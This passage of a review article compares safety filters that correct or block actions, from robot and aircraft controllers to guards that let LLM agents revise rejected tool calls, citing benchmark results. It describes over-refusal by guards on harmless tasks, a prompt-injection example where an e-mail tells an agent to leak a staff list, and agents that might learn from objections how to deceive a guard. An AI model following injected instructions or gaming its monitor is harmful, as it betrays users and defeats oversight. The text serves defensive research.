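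They also varied what the controller learned from. After each step, a learning algorithm stores the action and its reward. If the filter has changed the action, the designer must decide which version to store. Suppose the controller proposed 0.9 and the machine executed 0.5:

| Name of the method | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.9 | Reward for what the machine did |
| Adaption penalty | 0.9 | The same reward minus a penalty |
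| Safe action | 0.5 | Reward for what the machine did |
| Both | 0.9 and 0.5, separately | With the penalty for 0.9, without it for 0.5 |

None of the filtered controllers violated the safety rules. The unfiltered ones did so on both tasks, even after their performance had levelled off.

In the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. Both replacement and projection did best with the adaption penalty, which raised their reward above the average for unfiltered controllers. Storing the safe action helped projection but hurt replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement changes actions more, so the stored action is less likely to be one the controller would have chosen.

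They advised against projection unless the designer already has a suitable safety formula, because small numerical errors sometimes left the filter's calculation without a solution. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites this benchmark for the view that replacement performs best, but two balancing tasks are a narrow basis for that view. In both tasks, the machine performs best well inside the safe region, and projection tends to keep it at the edge of that region. Projection may do better when the shortest route runs close to an obstacle.

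### Whether a filter costs performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that filtering need not reduce the reward a controller can eventually earn. Their proof assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it could take the machine out of the largest region where it can stay safe forever. The argument is roughly as follows:

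1. A controller that is already safe passes through the filter unchanged, so filtering doesn't rule out any safe behaviour.
2. Whatever an unsafe controller proposes, the machine executes only safe actions.
3. The best controller with the filter therefore earns exactly as much as the best safe controller.

This holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. With a perfect filter, the choice between replacement and projection can affect how quickly a controller learns, but not the best result it could reach.

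Real filters are usually stricter than this. In the corridor, a robot that can change speed instantly could move at 0.9 for a tenth of a second and still have 41 centimetres to stop. The filter's rule forbids this, so it may slow the robot permanently. Still, when Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car with two imperfect filters, it earned at least as much reward as unfiltered cars.

Projection can make learning difficult because it replaces different unsafe actions with the same safe one, a problem that Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). The corridor filter, for example, turns 0.6, 0.9 and 1 into 0.5. All three earn the same reward, so the controller gets no sign that 0.6 was nearly safe. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the square of the correction, which pushes the controller towards the safe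 range. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.01 for a proposal of 0.6 and 0.16 for 0.9.

They also tested treating the filter as part of the controller, so that the learning algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one. With action aliasing, this calculation can fail, because changing the proposal from 0.9 to 0.89 still produces 0.5. For an algorithm that always proposes the same action in the same state, this approach often did worse than treating the filter as part of the outside world, and some training runs never settled. Adding penalties largely solved the problem. The approach then usually matched or beat the alternative, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

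Penalties don't always help. They slightly reduced another algorithm's performance in a navigation task where the best route ran close to obstacles. Large penalties also hurt some pendulum controllers.

A filter can keep a machine safe without making it good at its task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter heavily corrected a drifting car's steering at the start of training, but the car still strayed so far from its path that the trial ended early. The filter had less to correct as the controller improved.

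### Controllers that depend on their filter

A controller trained with a safety filter may never learn to act safely without it. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained controllers to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight. With a small penalty for corrections, the controllers averaged 212.6 out of 250 with the filter on and 11.2 with it off. With a penalty 100 times as large, they averaged 210.7 both with and without the filter, but still broke the safety limits without it.

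Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured the same effect with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. They tested each controller in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

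When the filter was removed, the controller trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. Training with only the penalty worked almost as well as training with both, so the penalty probably accounts for most of what the controller learned about safety. Removing the filter from the controller trained with both still raised the number of failures from 10 to 73.

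Yang and colleagues nevertheless ran a real humanoid robot without a filter, because noisy sensors and limited computing power make filters difficult to use. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs, which is encouraging, but nothing would have corrected it if it had made a mistake.

Adding a filter only after training also causes problems. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' basic controller, trained without a filter or a penalty, scored 222.1 by itself and 200.2 with the filter. Such a controller may repeatedly push against a limit while the filter pushes back, causing a jerky motion known as chattering. Training with the filter reduced chattering. On a real drone, the best controller trained with the filter scored 20% higher than the basic one.

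Newer work generally keeps the filter on after training. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robot controllers use the same filter in training and in operation, and learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) omits safety from the task reward and leaves it to the filter. Oh and colleagues' proof also requires the same filter to stay on. Relying on the filter is acceptable if it stays on, but it must then keep working for as long as the machine operates.

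### When the filter's model is wrong

To judge an action, a filter needs a model of how the machine will respond. Even if the guard and the executor take 0.5 to mean the same command, the filter may wrongly predict the motion that follows. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the model can be simpler than the real machine, but it must allow for everything relevant to safety that the machine might do. Without such a model, the filter can't guarantee safety.

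Suppose the corridor floor is slippery and can change the robot's velocity by up to 0.2 metres per second in either direction. If the filter's model includes this, the filter narrows the safe range to between −0.3 and 0.3. Otherwise it sends 0.5, and the robot may move at 0.7.

Prediction error is also difficult to measure. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared their model's predictions with actual flights. The largest error was 0.0205 in simulation, but 0.1267 on the real drone. Because the real data contained many outliers, they set the filter's allowance for error at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations. The filter's formal guarantee therefore didn't cover the largest errors they had measured.

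Oh and colleagues' tests show how much the type of check matters. One of their filters simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could then come to a safe stop. This filter prevented every violation. The other used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than with no filter.

If the model is right and the machine starts in a state that the filter has verified, at least one verified action is always available. If the start is unsafe or the model is faulty, there may be none. On the slippery floor, when a robot has only 15 centimetres free on each side, the rule for the right wall requires it to move left at 0.05 or more, and the rule for the left wall requires it to move right at 0.05 or more. No speed satisfies both rules, so the filter can't verify any as safe, even though careful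 steering might still avoid both walls.

A filter that plans several steps ahead can continue with the last plan it verified, or hand over to a fail-safe controller. The shields in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) estimate the probability that each action will eventually lead to harm. They normally allow only actions whose probability is below a chosen threshold, such as 5%. If even the least risky action has a 20% chance of harm, the shield allows it, which is sensible but exceeds the safety limit.

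### When stopping is dangerous

A guard for a shell can always refuse a command, and the shell then does nothing. A guard for a moving machine has to send some action, because the machine keeps moving. Krasowski and colleagues note that "taking no action" usually means sending zero, which is itself an action with consequences. A drone that gets zero thrust falls, for example. The corridor robot stands still at zero if the floor is dry, but on the slippery floor, 10 centimetres from the right wall, it has to move left at 0.1 or more, so the filter would reject zero as unsafe.

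A car is safe once it has stopped, but it needs room to brake. Oh and colleagues' more reliable filter checks for that room before it allows an action. If it checked only when a collision was imminent, it would be too late to block or replace the action.

An aeroplane can't stop in the air. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes automatic systems that prevent aircraft from flying into the ground. When such a system predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. It can supervise a human pilot or a complex flight controller whose safety is hard to verify.

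The system replaces the pilot's action with a fixed manoeuvre, which may be very different from what the pilot was doing. Projection would stay closer to the pilot's intention, but *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives practical reasons to prefer a simple manoeuvre. Older aircraft have limited computers, and people trust a manoeuvre they understand. Pilots already knew the manoeuvre from training and viewed the system very favourably.

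The system also has to give back control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* requires it to begin the manoeuvre when the predicted escape path would cut into the terrain or a safety margin around it, and to end the manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

Intervening too early also has drawbacks. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) warns that it disrupts pilots and reduces their trust. The system it describes waits until the last moment and then uses the strongest permitted pull, so the aircraft reaches the safety margin without entering it. Waiting interrupts less legal flying but leaves less room for error in the model of the aircraft or the terrain.

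Aircraft collision-avoidance systems can warn the pilot of another aircraft and recommend a manoeuvre, but leave the pilot to carry it out. This works only if the pilot responds correctly and in time, and a guard can't depend on an untrusted controller to do that.

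## Asking a language model to revise an unsafe action or answer

Many guards for AI agents depend on the untrusted agent to correct itself. When such a guard rejects an action, it gives the agent a reason and lets it propose another. The guard keeps control even if the agent doesn't correct itself, because it can reject the next proposal too. An agent that can try again usually completes more of the user's task than one that the guard stops, but the guard then has to judge more proposals correctly.

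### Stopping, objecting and rewriting

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a room for the date given in an e-mail. An attacker has added a line to the e-mail telling the agent to send the staff list to an outside address, and the agent proposes to do so. Designers have three main options:

- The guard can stop the task. It then has no new version to check, but the user gets no room.
- The guard can withhold the action and return its objection to the agent, which proposes something else, such as booking the room. In the systems described below, the guard checks the new proposal before it runs.
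- A second model can rewrite the rejected output, using the guard's criticism. Designers mostly use this for answers. The guard can check the rewritten version, but it has to be set up to do so.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it sends its objection back to Claude. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the classifier reviews every tool call, so it also checks revised ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude usually responds to a block by finding a safer way to proceed or asking the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

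AI control is the study of how to use AI models safely even if they may be working against their users. Researchers in this field have tested having a trusted model edit an untrusted model's output.

A revised action has not been verified in advance, unlike an aircraft's fixed escape manoeuvre. The revision is also new text from a model, so the guard and the tool can still parse it differently.

### Rewriting answers that fail a check

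Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, compared several ways of repairing a chatbot's answers. They work for Responsible AI Labs, which makes the product they tested. RAIL Guard scores an answer from 0 to 10 in eight areas, including safety, privacy and reliability. In the test, an answer failed if it scored below 7 overall.

Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered questions about healthcare, finance, law, education, customer support and programming. Of their 4,276 answers, 426 failed. Verma and colleagues tried to repair each failed answer in three ways, with up to three attempts, and RAIL Guard scored every new version. A separate judge, GPT-5.2, rated the usefulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

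| Method | Answers that passed | Passed, leaving out three areas | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0% | | 4.70 |
| The same model tries again without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| The same model revises its answer with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| A second model rewrites the answer with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The second model got nearly every answer past the check, but made the answers 22% less useful on average. When the original models revised their own answers, the answers stayed useful, but only 60.3% passed.

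The table's third column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity, the areas in which more than 80% of all answers scored badly. Remediation lowered the accountability scores. Verma and colleagues think better rewriting can't fix the problems in these three areas, because models don't reliably cite sources or offer diverse perspectives.

Retrying without feedback worked fairly well, probably because answers vary between attempts. Since 90% of first answers passed, a model that gave a poor one had a reasonable chance of doing better on another try.

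The 96.9% pass rate is limited evidence that the answers improved, because the same scoring system generated the criticism and determined whether the rewritten versions passed. The second model also had instructions to satisfy all eight areas, so it may have used the criticism to raise the scores without making the answers better by a human reader's standards. Verma and colleagues say future work should compare the scores with human judgments. The final versions averaged 7.24, only just above the pass mark.

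Few of the original failures involved danger. Only 0.9% of the 4,276 answers scored badly on safety, while 93% scored badly on transparency, which includes citing sources and admitting limitations. Programming answers made up 175 of the 426 failures, and it is unclear what diverse perspectives would add to code. The experiment is therefore better evidence about raising an answer's score than about making a dangerous answer safe.

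Revision can also make an answer worse. When the original models revised their 426 answers with feedback, 169 still failed, and 21 of those had become worse. That is about 5% of all the answers. The 12.4% that Verma and colleagues report is a share of the remaining failures.

### Whether an objection works better than stopping

RAIL Guard can also check tool calls. Verma and colleagues gave the same four models 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, e-mail, files and system administration. Without a guard, the agents carried out an unsafe call in 10.6% of runs. That rate fell to 7.7% when RAIL Guard checked each call before it ran, and to 7.1% when it also returned blocked calls to the agent for revision.

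The total reduction of a third is statistically significant, but most of it comes from checking. The unsafe rate was 7.7% without revision and 7.1% with it, a difference of about ten in 1,600 runs. If revision had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 61% of the time (p = 0.614). With revision, Gemini's unsafe rate fell from 5.6% to 4.0%, but GPT-5.3's rose from 13.2% to 14.0%.

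The agents attempted only 31 revisions, and none switched to a different unsafe call. This is encouraging but doesn't rule out such switches. If 9% of revisions led to another unsafe call, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 31. Task completion hardly changed. The paper reports it as 70% to 71% in all conditions in the text, but as 34% to 38% in a figure caption.

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) also compared revision with blocking, and found a much larger benefit for the user's task. They trained a guard, TS-Guard, to judge whether the user's request is harmful, whether a proposed call is connected to an attack, and whether the call is safe. One version of their system ended the run when the guard detected an attack. The other, TS-Flow, gave the guard's analysis to the agent so that it could revise its plan. The guard ran before every tool call in both versions,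 so it also checked the revised calls in TS-Flow.

The tests gave agents ordinary tasks along with an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo puts these instructions in material the agent reads while working in areas such as banking and travel. Agent Security Bench (ASB) puts them in the user's request or in a tool's results.

| Agent and test | Attacks that succeeded: no guard | Stopping | Objection | User tasks completed: no guard | Stopping | Objection |
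|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o, ASB, request | 82.3% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o, ASB, tool results | 80.0% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.6% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 42.6% | 36.5% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB, request | 95.3% | 5.8% | 7.3% | 18.8% | 4.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB, tool results | 86.5% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 58.1% |

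In all six comparisons, the agents completed more tasks when they received an objection than when the task was stopped, but slightly more attacks succeeded. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, task completion rose from 20.8% to 42.8%, while attack success rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The version that stopped tasks also used another model to filter the agent's input, which may account for some of the small differences in safety.

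Agents given an objection also completed more tasks than agents without a guard. Mou and colleagues explain that an unguarded agent may waste steps pursuing the attacker's goal. GPT-4o averaged 3.8 steps per AgentDojo task with TS-Flow and 6.4 without it.

An objection is less helpful when the user's request is itself harmful, because the agent has no legitimate task to complete. Mou and colleagues tested this with AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests scored by how much of the harmful task the agent completes, so lower is better. Here too, stopping the agent did slightly better than objecting. With GPT-4o, stopping scored 4.3 and objecting scored 6.0, and with Qwen the scores were 6.6 and 6.8.

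### What the guard tells the agent

An objection helps more when it explains the problem. Mou and colleagues gave the Qwen agent only TS-Guard's safety rating, without the analysis. In the ASB test with the attacker's instructions in tool results, attack success rose from 7% to 26%, and task completion fell from 58% to 52%. Without an explanation, an agent that gets a bad rating may not realize that the attacker's instruction is the problem, and may try to follow it in another way.

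Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, make the guard choose between revising and stopping. Their system, TRIAD, has three decisions:

1. "Proceed" lets the action run.
2. "Update" withholds the action and sends the agent an analysis of what went wrong. The guard checks the agent's new proposal and can ask for up to three updates. If it still hasn't approved an action by then, the run ends.
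3. "Refuse" tells the agent to decline the task without using any more tools.

In the meeting room example, the right decision is "update" because the user's request is legitimate. If the user had asked the agent to steal the staff list, the right decision would be "refuse".

Sun and colleagues trained a guard called Tri-Guard to make these decisions, using example runs that a stronger model had annotated. They tested it on ASB with four agents and compared it with the model from which they had trained it:

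| Guard in TRIAD | Attacks that succeeded, request | User tasks completed, request | Attacks that succeeded, tool results | User tasks completed, tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 15.4% | 69.0% | 41.5% |
| Model before training | 5.6% | 26.3% | 5.4% | 26.5% |
| Tri-Guard | 13.0% | 64.5% | 7.8% | 72.7% |

Before training, the model chose "refuse" more often, which made it safer against these attacks but left most of the users' tasks unfinished. Tri-Guard allowed far more tasks to be finished, but it let through more than twice as many attacks when the attacker's instructions were in the request. When the instructions were in tool results, the share of attacks let through rose by only 2.4 percentage points. A company might accept this tradeoff for room bookings but not for bank transfers.

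This doesn't directly compare revision with blocking, because the training may have changed the guard's judgment in other ways. A direct comparison would keep Tri-Guard's decisions but stop the task whenever it asks for an update.

Even Tri-Guard caused some unnecessary refusals. Depending on the agent, the refusal rate on AgentHarm's harmless tasks was 0% to 4% without it and 13% to 19% with it. Tri-Guard also slowed the agent, raising the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds with one model.

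Sun and colleagues also reran ToolSafe with three of their agents. Attack success was low, between 3% and 10%, but the agents completed only 1.5% to 16% of the users' tasks. In ToolSafe's own ASB tests, agents completed 19% to 58%. The two papers used different agents and test settings. According to Sun and colleagues, ToolSafe mainly gives a generic hint to try safer tools, while Mou and colleagues got their best results by passing on the guard's full analysis. If the rerun used only a hint, this may explain part of the gap. Each team's system did best in that team's own tests, so we can't tell from these papers how well revision preserves task completion elsewhere.

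Sun and colleagues could not test ToolSafe with GPT-5.1 because ToolSafe recognizes only tool calls written in a particular text format, which GPT-5.1 often didn't use.

A guard can also save tasks by raising fewer false alarms. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) changed their training method to give more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the guard was judging less accurately. On AgentDojo, this raised task completion from 85.3% to 90.7%, but also raised attack success from 0.9% to 1.2%. Some of the tasks that a blocking guard loses are therefore lost because it mistakes safe actions for unsafe ones.

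### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, e-mail and calendars. Most were ordinary tasks, but 182 added a difficulty such as missing data, a tool error or planted instructions.

The guard checks whether a tool call's values are valid, whether the call is relevant, and whether the agent has skipped a necessary tool. For example, if an agent tries to create a calendar event without first checking for conflicts, the guard points this out and the agent can revise its plan. After two unsuccessful retries, the guard blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the run's history and all the guard's objections.

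Without the guard, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 scenarios and passed 429. With the guard, it passed 30 of the 151 and failed two of the 429. Language models don't always respond the same way twice, so some results might have changed on a second run without the guard. But chance alone would probably have turned more than two of the 429 passes into failures. Across the six models tested, the guard raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points.

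Naik and colleagues compared the guard with no guard and with safety instructions in the agent's prompt, but not with blocking alone. Their score requires a correct answer and the correct sequence of tool calls. Blocking can prevent a wrong call but can't add a missing one, and skipped calls were the most common failure, so revision is well suited to this test. The results would be more convincing with an independent judge, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, acted as the guard and scored the agents. It did, however, agree with human judgments in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

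Revision helped much less in *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), where dangers were harder to recognize. The researchers took computer tasks that their agent could already complete and changed the surroundings so that an obvious shortcut would do damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from the browser history. The researchers added other entries that the agent should keep, so deleting the whole history would complete the task but also destroy those entries.

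If the guard rejected an action, it explained why, and the agent could try twice more. The guard checked each new proposal and ended the run if it rejected all three. These were the results for 45 tasks:

| Outcome | Without a guard | With a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed with damage | 17 | 15 |
| Ended by the guard | | 2 |

The guard made one unsafe run safe, but it ended two others, one of which would have succeeded. It had judged single actions more accurately than any other guard tested, at 80%, but the guards did much worse on actions from these altered tasks. An objection can help only if the guard notices the danger, and here the situations that misled the agent often misled the guard too.

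### What a second check can show

When a revised action passes the second check, either the fault is gone or the guard no longer detects it. In the room-booking example, the agent might leave the staff list alone, or it might copy the list to a folder that outsiders can open. A guard that checks only outgoing e-mail would approve the copying.

None of these studies was designed to measure how often a revision keeps the fault and gets past the guard. The closest evidence is that none of the 31 revisions in the RAIL Guard test switched to another unsafe call. But some of the benchmarks would count a fault the guard missed as a failure. AgentDojo and ASB record whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, whatever the guard decided, and *OSGuard* checks the state of the computer after the run. The large falls in attack success with ToolSafe and TRIAD therefore can't be explained just by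 the guards approving their own revisions. The pass rates for RAIL Guard's rewritten answers could be, because RAIL Guard itself decided which answers passed.

A second check may also approve a revision that has become less useful. RAIL Guard approved nearly all the second model's answers, even though another judge found them much less useful.

Every retry also gives the guard another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a guard misses 5% of unsafe proposals and its mistakes are independent. If it stops the task at the first rejection, an unsafe proposal has a 5% chance of getting through. If it lets the agent try up to three times and every proposal is unsafe, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Most agents don't keep proposing unsafe actions after an objection, so the real increase should be smaller. With TRIAD, 93% of requests for an update led to an approval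 or a refusal after one more proposal. The extra chances for error may still help explain why stopping was slightly safer in every ToolSafe comparison.

A detailed objection helps a cooperative agent find a safe alternative, but an agent working against the user could use it to learn what the guard looks for. The tests above mostly involved agents that had made mistakes or been misled by outsiders, so they provide little evidence about agents that deliberately revise their actions to deceive the guard.

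Revision can also hide the problem from people. A user whose task is stopped has a reason to ask what happened, but if the agent revises its plan and books the room, the user may never learn that the e-mail contained an attack. Naik and colleagues' guard alerts a person only when the retries run out. Showing the user the rejected action along with the result would reveal the attack without giving up the booking.
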